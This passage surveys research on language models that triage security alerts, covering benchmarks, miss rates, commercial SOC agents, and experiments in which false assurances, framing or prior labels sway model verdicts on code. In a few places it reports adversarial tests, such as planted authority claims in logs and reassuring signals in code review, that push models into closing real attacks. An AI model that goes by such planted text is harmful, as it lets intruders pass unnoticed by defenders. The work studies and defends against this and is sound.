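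Other results from SIABench support this explanation. Its second part has 25 full incidents, each with a series of questions about what the attacker did. GPT-5 correctly answered an average of 81% of the questions per incident but got every answer right in only five incidents. Models often failed because they used a wrong command or because an early mistake made later answers wrong. These questions are harder than deciding whether an alert is real, so the two tasks are only loosely comparable.

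Scores also depend on the mix of real and harmless alerts. Closing every alert would score only 50% on the first set, where half the alerts were real, but 85.7% on the second, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner. The mix doesn't explain why GPT-5 missed so few attacks, because a model that judges each alert separately gets no information about how common attacks are in the test. People do notice how common attacks are, and might have done worse on the second set for that reason.

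The second set also has too few true alerts to measure the miss rate. GPT-5 was 97.1% accurate but missed one of the five true alerts. That is a miss rate of 20%, though with so few alerts the real rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 72%. Every model in the table recognised four of the five, so their accuracy on this set differed only because of the harmless alerts.

The two benchmarks also tested different models. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1, and neither paper reports GPT-5's results on ALERT-BENCH, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the better model. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in SIABench, also made the opposite error, calling 18 of the 50 harmless alerts real, while GPT-4.1 in ALERT-BENCH rarely escalated harmless alerts.

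### A verdict of "uncertain"

The agents described so far had to close an alert or send it on. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, April 2026) describes a workflow in which the model can also answer "uncertain". The model plans the searches in one call, summarises the results in a second, and in a third either returns a verdict or requests one more round.

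One benchmark tested four models on a single imagined alert that read "Suspicious behaviour". The evidence came from two half-hour periods of logs from the same web server, one during an attack and one with no attack. Each model judged each period 100 times.

| Model | Attack: malicious / benign / uncertain | No attack: malicious / benign / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
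| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |

If every uncertain verdict goes to an analyst, GPT-5-mini misses nothing but saves no work, because it never closed an alert. Claude 3 Haiku did better, closing 89 of the 100 harmless runs and never calling the attack benign. But the 100 runs are repeated readings of the same two half-hours, so they measure how consistent a model is, not how often it would miss other attacks.

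The researchers also tested the models without the searches, giving them only the alert and a short overview of the logs. In the attack period, GPT-5-mini always answered "uncertain" in this test, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 99 times in 100. The paper's text describes all the models as calling the attack benign, but only Gemma did so in every run. The difference matters because an alert marked "uncertain" can still reach a person.

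Whether an alert labelled undetermined gets further investigation depends on the system around the model. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) includes "Undetermined" among the labels for alerts that need no action. An attack with too little evidence to classify would then leave the queue, whereas the workflow by Eilertsen and colleagues would recommend further investigation.

CORTEX divides triage among several copies of a model with different jobs, such as choosing which checks to run, gathering evidence and weighing it. It escalates an alert if any check warrants it. Unlike ALERT-BENCH and SIABench, its test used alerts and investigations from working SOCs. CORTEX scored an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single model with the same tools.

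Wei and colleagues do not report a miss rate, and their F1 of 0.78 is compatible with missing anything from none to 36% of the alerts that needed action. They report that false positives fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they define this rate as a share of the alerts that the system said needed no action. By that definition, one in seven of the system's closures would be wrong, though the rest of the paper treats the figure as a measure of unnecessary escalations.

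This test also appears to use the verdicts of the SOCs' own analysts as its correct answers, so a model would be marked correct for closing a real attack that an analyst had wrongly closed.

### A challenger and stricter proof for closing

Tsegai and colleagues used their findings to design a new agent, AIDA, which separates the investigation from the verdict:

1. An investigator, which is one instance of the model, requests searches and proposes a verdict with evidence.
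2. An ordinary program runs the searches and records the results, marking separately those that found nothing and those that failed.
3. A challenger, a separate instance of the model, checks the proposal against the recorded evidence without seeing the investigator's reasoning.
4. A judge, another instance, decides or asks for another round of searches.

The judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs either evidence that positively explains the activity as harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. Under the instructions, failing to find related attacks is not enough by itself.

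On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%, and wrongly escalated 12 harmless alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, about the same as the share of attacks in the sample. If its error rates stayed the same in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts a day with 5 attacks, it would escalate about 17 alerts a day, 12 of them harmless. Each investigation took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so a day's alerts would cost about $110.

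The challenger and the judge contributed less to this than expected from the design. Their review changed the investigator's verdict 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the investigator had proposed to escalate. They never overturned a proposal to close a real attack, and the judge never asked for another round in these tests.

A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, gave similar results. The investigator alone caught 50 attacks and escalated five harmless alerts, while the complete system caught the same number and escalated one harmless alert. With the judge but no challenger, AIDA caught 52 attacks and escalated four harmless alerts. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The only difference not easily explained by chance came from removing the judge and letting the challenger decide, which raised the number of harmless alerts escalated from one to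 nine.

So the large fall in missed attacks came from the investigator. It is instructed to treat a missed attack as far worse than a wrong escalation and to try other searches when one finds nothing. It averaged 4.8 searches before a closure and 2.3 before an escalation. Only ten of its 225 attack investigations included a search that found nothing, compared with 97 to 208 for the other methods. All the methods searched the same logs with the same tools, so most of the other methods' empty results came from poorly chosen searches rather than missing records. However, four of AIDA's seven misses were among those ten investigations.

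AIDA was better than Direct-Prompt at telling attacks from harmless alerts, with a signal detection d' of about 4.1 compared with 3.3. It also escalated on less evidence, with a criterion close to the midpoint. The set procedure had the same two effects on the interns in Eindhoven.

There is reason to doubt that AIDA would do as well elsewhere. AIDA is instructed that with scans, the alert itself is often the only evidence, which suits a benchmark in which 98% of the attack alerts came from scanning a website. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They print AIDA's instructions but not those for the other five methods, so readers can't check how much of the improvement comes from better instructions. Of the five attack alerts that didn't come from probing the website, AIDA missed four, including one of the two about an intruder gaining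 administrator rights.

The results on a second set of logs, which includes password cracking and data theft, are somewhat reassuring. Only 20 of its 337 alerts (about 6%) came from attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and wrongly escalated two harmless alerts. In the one miss, the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so it found nothing but the original alert. The challenger and the judge then accepted the decision to close the alert. All three use the same model and see the same evidence, so they are less independent than three colleagues would be.

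The result also depends on the model. With the same procedure, the small model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, but Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 of 54 attacks. Gemma 4 31B missed none, though more than a third of its escalations were wrong.

### A fixed policy that decides first

AIDA relies on instructions to make a model cautious about closing alerts. Canale instead used ordinary software to limit which alerts a model could close. In his recommended system, an earlier detection stage gives each alert a risk score. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a score of at least 0.9 go to analysts regardless of the model's answer. The model can close the rest only if its reported confidence is at least 0.9.

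He tested this on three simulated companies with 209 attacks in total. The detection stage found 127 of them, and the policy guaranteed that 102 of those reached analysts. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4 to reach analysts, and none disappeared from the queue. False alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

With zero losses out of 25, the true loss rate could still be above 10%. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. When Canale generated three new companies after finalising the design, Gemini 4 left four detected attacks with no open alert.

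Most of the improvement came from better detection software rather than from the policy limiting what Gemini 4 could close. In one simulated company, analysts received 37% of all attacks when Gemini 4 worked behind the simpler detection software and 67% when it worked behind the better version, with the same number of false alerts. Across three companies, the policy let only four more attacks reach analysts and added 2.5 false alerts a day.

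The confidence requirement also fails if a model always reports high confidence. The trained Qwen models gave a confidence of 0.9 in every answer because all their training examples contained that number. The risk score doesn't depend on the model's output, so it still protected 102 attacks, but one of the models left 15 of the other 25 with no alert.

The policy can help only with attacks that the detection stage scores correctly, or at least detects. Canale tuned the detection rules on some types of attack and wrote the other types afterwards. The system detected 113 of the 128 attacks of the types used for tuning, but only 14 of the 81 attacks of the later types.

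## Experiments on the claims that sway a model's security verdict

Benchmarks count how often a model closes a real attack as harmless, but they rarely show which part of its input led to that verdict. For the night script, a triage model might receive the decoded command, a colleague's comment from last week and a ticket about a backup job. To measure how much the comment or the ticket matters, a researcher has to keep the evidence the same and change only the statements about it.

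Two experiments published in 2026 tested which claims sway a model's security verdict, each with eight or more models, but they used program code rather than alerts. The models had to decide whether a function, a short unit of a program, contained a security flaw. Applying the results to alerts is an inference. A model given a whole function can check most claims about it by reading the code, but the fact that settles an alert is often not in the logs.

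### True and false notes about the same code

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how models use the output of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. They used PrimeVul, a public collection of flawed functions paired with their repaired versions. Their analyser produced notes on risky operations, such as reading from a list at a position an outsider might control. Each note listed the checks protecting the operation and any that seemed to be missing.

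The researchers then falsified some of the notes in two ways. For a flawed function, they used a false assurance that the missing check existed, with a line number cited. In one example, the cited line only returned an error code. For a repaired function, they used a false alarm that an existing check was missing or did not protect the operation. A careful reader of the function could refute either claim. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so that a change in the verdict would come from the notes' content and not their presence.

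| Model | Flawed functions recognised, true notes → false assurance | Repaired functions cleared, true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning (smaller sample) | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| Qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances made DeepSeek-chat miss ten flawed functions that it had recognised with true notes, and it recognised only one that it had missed with true notes. False alarms did no damage and helped two of the models. When a note falsely claimed that a check was missing, the model often looked at the line, found the check and judged the function safe.

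Two of the four models did not miss more flaws after a false assurance, but they were so inclined to call code flawed that a note could hardly change their verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards what it claimed. They fixed this measure and a prediction before testing seven more models, although they published the registration only afterwards. On average, false assurances moved the new models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The gap between the two effects, calculated from unrounded figures, averaged 16 points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 24. Kimi-k2.6 was the exception, as it called nearly everything flawed and neither kind of note moved its verdicts. Four of the seven models recognised significantly fewer flaws after a false assurance, with drops of 13 to 19 points.

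The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On 300 new pairs, DeepSeek-chat lost only 6 points to false assurances, which could be due to chance, while Qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, lost 11. In an unplanned analysis of all their data, Liu and Gao found that each model lost 8 points.

Part of each loss may also come from using true notes as the baseline. On a flawed function, those notes include a warning that a check is missing, so a false assurance removes that warning as well as adding a reassurance. DeepSeek-chat recognised about 6 points more flaws with the true notes than with none, but the gain was not statistically reliable. If the gain was real, about half of the 11-point loss came from removing the warning.

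The prompt also described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the models a reason to believe the notes and may have made them more deferential overall. But the description can't explain why they believed assurances more than alarms, because it appeared with both.

### A reason to stop looking

The models' written answers suggest why the two kinds of note had different effects. DeepSeek-chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers and the false assurance in 28%, but these figures come from a phrase list that misses some disputes. Two other models labelled a sample of the answers and found a smaller gap, with rejections in 70–81% of the false-alarm cases and 43–50% of the false-assurance cases.

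Liu and Gao propose that an alarm is a claim that something is missing at a particular place, so the natural response is to look for it. An assurance is a claim that somebody has already done the work, which gives the model a reason to stop looking there and turn to other operations. They add that the answers they collected are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Training that rewards agreeing with users could produce the same pattern, and so could the security wording of the prompt, which may make warnings stand out.

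Another possibility is that false assurances are harder to refute, because a model has to establish that the code contains no such check, whereas it can disprove a false alarm by finding one. Liu and Gao tested this by asking DeepSeek-chat, in a separate request, to check every claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually refute both kinds when explicitly asked. But for complete functions, it refuted every false claim in 36 of 57 cases with assurances and 48 of 57 with alarms. Difficulty therefore probably explains some of the gap, though the test covered only one model.

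Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms in the first set of functions. When it disputed an assurance, its verdict was right 35 times out of 37. This supports the link between checking a claim and resisting it, but it also means that not every model habitually accepts assurances.

An innocent reading of an alert, such as "known admin activity", resembles the false assurance because it implies that somebody has already explained the event. If the code results carry over, a model that reads such a comment will tend to build on it and search elsewhere. The alert itself resembles the alarm, so a model would check it, but could still wrongly reject it. In the separate checking test, DeepSeek-chat also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings. A triage model with the same scepticism would question the alert and accept the comment, and both tendencies would make it more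 likely to close the alert.

### Getting a model to check

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes, and some of the simplest did little. Printing the text of each cited line beside the note did not help, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances did not help when the assurances were false, and it made the model miss more flaws when the notes were true.

The most promising instruction presented each assurance as a claim still to verify. Under false assurances, it raised the share of flawed functions that DeepSeek-chat recognised from 64% to 82%. On other functions, the share rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. The researchers had chosen the best of four wordings using the same functions that produced the first result, which favours a lucky wording. A SOC that adjusts its triage prompt on last month's alerts and measures the improvement on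 the same alerts has the same problem.

A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code in a separate request, and the main request then listed the refuted claims as contradicted. In a test of 300 unseen pairs, with the hypothesis fixed beforehand, DeepSeek-chat's recognition under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus gained 6 points, which was not significant, and may have lost 5 points when the notes were true.

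Each check here went back to the code, whereas in ALERT-BENCH, where self-review made triage verdicts worse, the model mostly reread its own conclusions. The judge in Tsegai and colleagues' triage agent is told to base its confidence on the evidence and not on how persuasive the arguments were. That is sensible, but this kind of instruction proved unreliable on code. A triage system could instead have a program look up the ticket that a comment mentions and pass on what the ticket covers.

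Liu and Gao also tested something close to an order effect by having the model reach a verdict before it saw any notes and then reconsider with them. Only this version made true notes measurably useful. It helped by just 5 points against false assurances, and the researchers did not count that gain as reliable. The request to reconsider also described the tool as "sometimes wrong" and asked for quotations from the code, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of seeing the notes later.

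### Framing, earlier verdicts and authors

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, varied statements that say nothing specific about the code. They tested eight models on 435 PrimeVul pairs, written in C and C++, and on about 2,200 flawed functions in Java and Python. Every statement came in a reassuring and an alarming version:

- For framing by consequences, the prompt said either that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly or that missing a flaw can lead to a serious breach.
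- For framing by task, it asked the model either to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them.
- For anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, it said that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". A softer version said that the code had passed or not passed its security checks.
- For the author's standing, it attributed the code to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer.

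The table gives, in percentage points, the share of flawed C and C++ functions that each model recognised with the alarming version minus the share it recognised with the reassuring version. A negative number means the model found more flaws after the reassurance.

| Model | Consequences | Task | Explicit earlier verdict | Passed or failed checks | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | 36 | 15 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
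| LLaMA 3.3 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 20 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 26 | 30 | 28 | 10 | 22 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 30 | 26 | −9 | 22 | 24 |
| GPT 5.2 | 21 | 11 | −9 | 0 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 17 | 28 | 10 | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Framing moved every model in the expected direction. Of the two statements about consequences, the one about delays lowered recognition by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about breaches changed almost nothing. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate this task with the danger of a breach, so only the concern about delays added something new.

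Not all of this is bias, because a judge told that false alarms delay the work has learned a consequence of errors, which is a good reason to move its criterion. AIDA's instructions used the same effect in the opposite direction. But the size of the response should concern anyone who writes triage prompts. If a sentence about keeping the queue manageable has a similar effect on alerts, it could cause many missed attacks.

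Of these statements, an earlier verdict is most like a colleague's closed alert. For most of the models that moved as expected, an explicit "SAFE" had a much stronger effect than "passed". Compared with a neutral prompt, "SAFE" lowered the share of flaws Claude recognised by 12 points, and "passed" lowered it by 2. Alarming verdicts had about the same effect in either wording. A triage model might therefore give more weight to a label such as "Benign Positive" than to a vaguer remark that someone had looked at the alert, though nobody seems to have tested this.

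### Models that moved the other way

The share of flaws that GPT 5.2 recognised fell by 9 points when the prompt said that an analysis had marked the code vulnerable. It also called fewer of the repaired functions vulnerable, so the label made it less likely to flag code of either kind. The "SAFE" label left its recognition of flaws almost unchanged. Mistral Small 3 shifted away from explicit verdicts, whether safe or vulnerable, but followed the softer ones. The same reversals appeared in the Java and Python functions, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but Shahriar and colleagues don't know the cause.

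An overall change near zero can also hide an effect. Claude's overall recognition hardly changed with the author's standing, because the 12 flaws it recognized only when a junior developer was named as the author nearly offset the 15 it recognized only when a security engineer was named. A SOC that compared total miss rates with and without a named administrator in the alert might likewise conclude that the name made no difference, even though it changed which attacks the model missed. The same comment could also have the opposite effect on a different model.

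Across all the models and statements, the share of repaired functions wrongly called vulnerable rose and fell almost exactly with the share of flaws recognised. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to a volume knob. In signal detection terms, the statements changed how readily the models called a function vulnerable (the criterion) but not how well they told flawed functions from repaired ones (sensitivity). A reassurance about the author led GPT 5.2 to correctly flag nine more flawed functions, but the model named the actual flaw in only two of them and was partly right about two more. The correct verdicts with wrong explanations resemble those that Moosmann and colleagues collected from analysts.

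The models were poor at this task to begin with. Their precision stayed between 49% and 55% in a sample where half the functions were flawed. A model that recognises 80% of the flaws at 55% precision also flags about 65% of the repaired functions, which gives a d' of about 0.45, compared with about 3.3 for Direct-Prompt in ALERT-BENCH. A model that can barely tell flawed functions from repaired ones has more verdicts close to the criterion, so any statement can change many of them. The effects on clear-cut alerts are therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

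The results for different kinds of flaw agree with this. An earlier verdict changed recognition by an average of 17 points for flaws that can be found only by following the program's logic, and by 10 points for those with a recognisable pattern. If the same holds for alerts, a reassuring comment would matter least for a well-known hacking tool and most for an administrator's script that could be harmless or malicious.

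Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning. They also combined several reassuring signals in a simulated code review to test whether a dishonest contributor could exploit the effect. The combined signals made Claude reverse 16% of its earlier detections and LLaMA 3.3 reverse 97%. Telling the models to ignore such context helped GPT 5.2 and Gemini but not Claude, which then missed slightly more.

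### General verdicts and specific claims

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues found that most models call more repaired functions vulnerable after an alarming label, whereas Liu and Gao's false alarms often helped models recognize such functions as safe. This is probably because a model can test the claim that a named operation lacks a check by looking at a particular line, while the label "VULNERABLE" doesn't identify anything specific to test.

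Both general verdicts and specific claims occur in triage. "A colleague closed this alert last week" is a general verdict, and it might make a model less willing to escalate. "Backup job, moved to 02:00, see ticket" is a specific claim, and the question is whether the model opens the ticket to check it.

Other research gives reasons for caution about both results. Liu and Gao cite an experiment by Thornton in which misleading comments inside the code had no significant effect on leading models, though it used only 100 samples. The introduction to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) says that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported on classic tests of bias. Those tests are famous, and models may have seen the answers in training, so this is weaker evidence of how they would judge an unfamiliar ticket.

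Neither code experiment tested people on the same functions, so the results can't show whether models are more or less easily reassured than analysts. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), a paper on anchoring in language models, mentions comparisons of models and people on numerical estimates, and warns that similar behaviour can come from different processes.

### What exists for logs and alerts

Few experiments vary the claims that accompany logs, and most of those test claims planted by attackers. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added a false claim of authority to malicious entries in synthetic logs. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, called 68% of these entries benign, but only 15% when the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted data. The planted text also told the model what to answer, so the results don't show whether the model believed the claim or followed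 the instruction.

Canale tested his complete triage system against an attacker who wrote innocent explanations into the data and revised them after feedback. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of the seven attacks that depended on the model's verdict. Both attacks stayed in the queue because each had another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks are too few to reliably estimate how often the explanations would work, but the results show why a second alert from an independent source matters.

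Two other benchmarks examine the opposite error. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models extracts from operating system logs covering 51 scenarios. The models tended to call harmless activity an attack, and their explanations suggest that unusual names and large volumes of activity led them to do so. An intruder who uses familiar names might arouse less suspicion, but the researchers did not test this by varying the names. They did vary the prompt, and the same change improved some models' results and worsened others'. *OpenSec* (2026) focuses on the problem of agents acting too readily when they respond to incidents amid misleading evidence.

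None of these experiments varies a genuine-looking ticket note, a named administrator, an earlier analyst's verdict or the order of the evidence while keeping the rest of the alert the same. The effect of an innocent explanation on a triage model is therefore still largely untested.

### The experiment that would settle it

A researcher could adapt Liu and Gao's design to alerts with known causes, both real attacks and harmless events that look like them. For the night script, the same alert and logs would appear in several versions:

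| Version | What accompanies the alert | What a careful judge would do |
|---|---|---|
| No note | Nothing | Investigate as usual |
| Matching ticket | A backup ticket for this script, server and hour | Confirm the match and close |
| Mismatched ticket | A backup ticket for a different script on the same server | Notice the difference and keep investigating |
| Earlier verdict | A colleague closed the same alert last week as benign | Treat it as weak evidence and find the reason |
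| Named administrator | The account's owner often works at night | Look for a sign that the owner was working |
| Warning | The account's password may have leaked | Check where the login came from |

The experiment needs the matching ticket because a ticket that covers exactly this job is good evidence, and a model that ignored every note would needlessly escalate harmless alerts. The harm comes from accepting the mismatched ticket as readily as the matching one. Each note should also appear once before the logs and once after them, with the same wording, to measure the effect of order.

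The model should be able to run searches, and the researcher should record whether it tested the note, because a model that opens the ticket and misreads it needs a different remedy from one that never opens it. Counting searches would not distinguish the two, since a model can run many searches without testing the note's claim.

Suppose a false note makes a model miss 12 attacks in 100 that it would otherwise catch, and catch two it would otherwise miss. By a standard calculation for paired verdicts, a test would need only about 110 attack alerts, each judged with and without the note, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The alerts would have to come from many different attacks, unlike those in ALERT-BENCH.

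Testing analysts on the same alerts would take much longer. People remember alerts they have seen, so each analyst could judge only one version of each alert. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% caused by the note, the study would need about 400 judgements of attack alerts, even ignoring differences between analysts. At the five minutes per case that Moosmann and colleagues allowed, that is 33 hours on attacks alone, or more than 300 hours in total if attacks made up a tenth of the alerts.

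## Triage models in live use and the analysts who supervise them

Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike sell language-model agents that can close alerts in a customer's SOC without anyone reading them. Their published accuracy figures mostly measure how often the agent agrees with human analysts, which leaves out attacks that both misjudge.

### What the agents may close

Microsoft introduced its Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 to sort emails that employees report as suspicious. It has since extended the agent to other alerts and renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent starts whenever a supported alert appears. It marks alerts it judges to be false alarms as false positives and resolves them, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the activity malicious. It records its reasons either way, and an analyst who disagrees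 can change the verdict. However, the default queue doesn't show resolved alerts, so someone has to look for the ones the agent closed.

The email version is generally available, while the cloud and identity versions are still in preview, meaning customers can try them before they are finished. The preview covers alerts about encoded shell scripts, the Linux counterpart of the night script, and about accounts that gain administrator rights. Administrators run such scripts and grant such rights for good reasons, so many of these alerts will be benign true positives. The agent has no label for benign true positives and would file them as false positives, which Microsoft elsewhere describes as alerts that a team does not want to see again.

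Google's Triage and Investigation agent labels an alert a true or false positive and gives a confidence level. A separate playbook, an automated workflow that the customer sets up, controls what happens to the alert next. In an example from Google's *Agentic Automation*, the playbook closes an alert when the agent labels it a false positive with high confidence, and sends less certain ones to an analyst. A more cautious customer can have the playbook pause and prompt an analyst to either escalate or close the alert, as in Google's *Triage and respond to cases*.

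Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that first assesses an alert's details and ends the investigation if the alert seems low risk. Otherwise, it searches for related network traffic, processes and earlier sightings. This saves money, but an intruder who uses an administrator's account and ordinary tools is more likely than most to look low risk at first.

CrowdStrike's product, Charlotte AI Detection Triage, judges alerts raised by software on individual machines. In its announcement, CrowdStrike (2025) says the product filters out false positives and closes low-risk alerts within limits that the customer defines. CrowdStrike also tells customers that their own criteria and playbooks determine whether an alert is escalated or closed.

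| Agent | What happens to an alert it judges harmless | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | The agent resolves it | Generally available for reported emails, in preview for cloud and identity alerts |
| Google Triage and Investigation agent | The customer's playbook closes it or sends it to an analyst | Agent generally available by June 2026, with its use in playbooks then in preview |
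| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage | The customer's settings decide | Generally available since February 2025 |

Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) report in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that Google's agent had investigated more than five million alerts by June 2026, and that it takes 60 seconds to do work that typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google gave no false-positive rates and no range of results across customers. Google also gave no miss rate, so the five million investigations show only that customers use the agent.

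### What 98% accuracy measures

CrowdStrike says that Charlotte triages alerts with over 98% accuracy. A footnote defines this as the share of decisions that match those of Falcon Complete, the CrowdStrike team that monitors customers' systems. In a blog post published the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) calls the figure an agreement rate, which is the better name. The company trained Charlotte on millions of past triage decisions, which it says came from the same team. The figure therefore measures how closely Charlotte matches the team it was reportedly trained on.

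The figure is still useful because Falcon Complete is an experienced professional team, and a model that reproduced its judgement at any hour would greatly help a small company with one analyst. But the figure can't be used to identify attacks that both the team and the model miss.

Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 alerts with labels from its own analysts. Ten of the alerts are real attacks, and the analysts wrongly labelled four of those harmless. A model that agrees with every label scores 100% and misses 40% of the attacks. Two other models show how little the score tells a buyer:

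| Model | Agreement with the labels | Attacks missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats every analyst's verdict | 100% | 4 |
| Is right about every alert | 99.6% | 0 |
| Closes every alert | 99.4% | 10 |

The test ranks the perfect model below the one that imitates the analysts. It also counts the perfect model's four best catches as false alarms, and an engineer who tries to remove those false alarms will make the model worse.

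CrowdStrike says that Charlotte saves customers more than 40 hours a week on average, assuming five minutes per alert. That makes about 480 alerts a week, so the 2% in disagreement would be about ten alerts. If 10 alerts in 1,000 were real attacks, as in the example above, a customer would see about five attacks a week, and all of them could be among those ten. The ten could also all be harmless alerts that the model escalated. The announcement does not give the number of each kind.

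Google uses the same measure but calls it "verdict alignment." *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (Willner, 2025) explains that the company continuously compares the agent's verdicts with those of humans who investigate the same alerts. Some of these investigators are customers, and others work for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. A specialist's fresh investigation is more reliable than a label assigned during a busy shift, although specialists make mistakes too. Google also tests the agent on sets of alerts with settled answers.

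Willner defines a "true positive" as an alert with enough evidence to justify further human review, and a "false positive" as one without substantial evidence for it. An alert about which the agent found nothing therefore counts as a false positive. The label covers both alerts explained by a backup job and alerts for which the logs were empty.

Microsoft has published GUIDE, a dataset of security incidents for training and testing triage models. Its labels are analysts' verdicts, so a model's score on it also measures agreement with those analysts.

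Researchers can count misses directly when they know the right answers. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, the agent tested missed 14 of 475 true positives, or 2.9%, and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. The paper compares this with the 85–90% of true positives that second-line analysts are supposed to detect, but the analysts did not judge the same cases. The human figure comes from "SOC operational data", which leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, so the true human detection rate is probably lower.

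### How a wrong closure reaches the model

An analyst's mistake can enter a model through feedback as well as training. Microsoft's agent continues to learn from feedback after a customer installs it. When analysts change one of its verdicts on a reported email, they can write a reason in plain language and choose to teach it to the agent. The software turns the reason into a "lesson", shows the analyst a preview and stores it in the agent's memory. The agent then uses the lesson as evidence when it judges similar emails. So far, this works only for email alerts.

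An analyst might teach the agent that invoices from a certain supplier are legitimate. If criminals later take over the supplier's mailbox, the invoices they send will also match that lesson. Microsoft checks that a new lesson is relevant and doesn't contradict an older one, but neither check shows whether the analyst was right.

The check for contradictions can keep an early mistake in place. If a second analyst tries to teach the agent that such invoices can be fraudulent, the software reports a conflict. The analyst has to reword the lesson or have a security administrator reject the old one. Until then, the old lesson remains in use.

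The feedback is probably also skewed toward teaching the agent to close more emails. Analysts mostly look at incidents that the agent left open, so the mistakes they notice are mostly harmless emails that it called malicious. They rarely read the emails it wrongly closed, so they rarely correct those mistakes. Microsoft has not published how many corrections go in each direction, but a team could count them on the page where the product lists all feedback.

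Lessons have an advantage over exclusions in detection rules because that page shows who wrote each lesson, when, and about which alert. The engineers whom Vermeer and colleagues interviewed often lacked such records for exclusions. A lesson also leaves the alert in place, so the agent still examines the email and writes an explanation that someone can read.

Analysts can also pass on their habits to a model through its instructions. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), analysts at a university SOC could edit a triage model's instructions, including when it should abandon a line of inquiry. In their own work, some stopped looking up outside addresses once the traffic had a plausible harmless explanation, such as a routine update service. An analyst who wrote that habit into the instructions would make the model stop at the same point every time.

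A team may also let a model search past cases. For the night script, it would find two alerts closed last week with the comment "known admin activity". If the second analyst copied the first and the model follows both, all three verdicts rest on one person's guess. A reviewer who sees three matching verdicts will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

Some systems instead give the model a baseline of normal activity on the network. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ANCHOR, which learns from records of harmless activity how programs, files and network connections usually interact. A language model then compares suspicious activity with that baseline. Zheng and colleagues report that an earlier system without a baseline described routine commands on a test machine as an attacker's reconnaissance, including one that only displays memory use.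 In their tests, the baseline contributed more than any other part to the quality of ANCHOR's accounts of attacks.

ANCHOR explicitly assumes that its records of normal activity come from a trusted environment with no attacker in it. If a SOC updated such a baseline with alerts its analysts had confirmed as false alarms, the first wrong closure would break this assumption. If the night script was an intruder's, its nightly copying would become part of the baseline, and the model would compare the intruder's new activity with the intruder's own earlier activity. ANCHOR updates its notes on a possible attack only with high-confidence findings. A SOC could be as strict with harmless findings by adding an alert to the baseline only after someone had established its cause.

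### When analysts see the model's verdict

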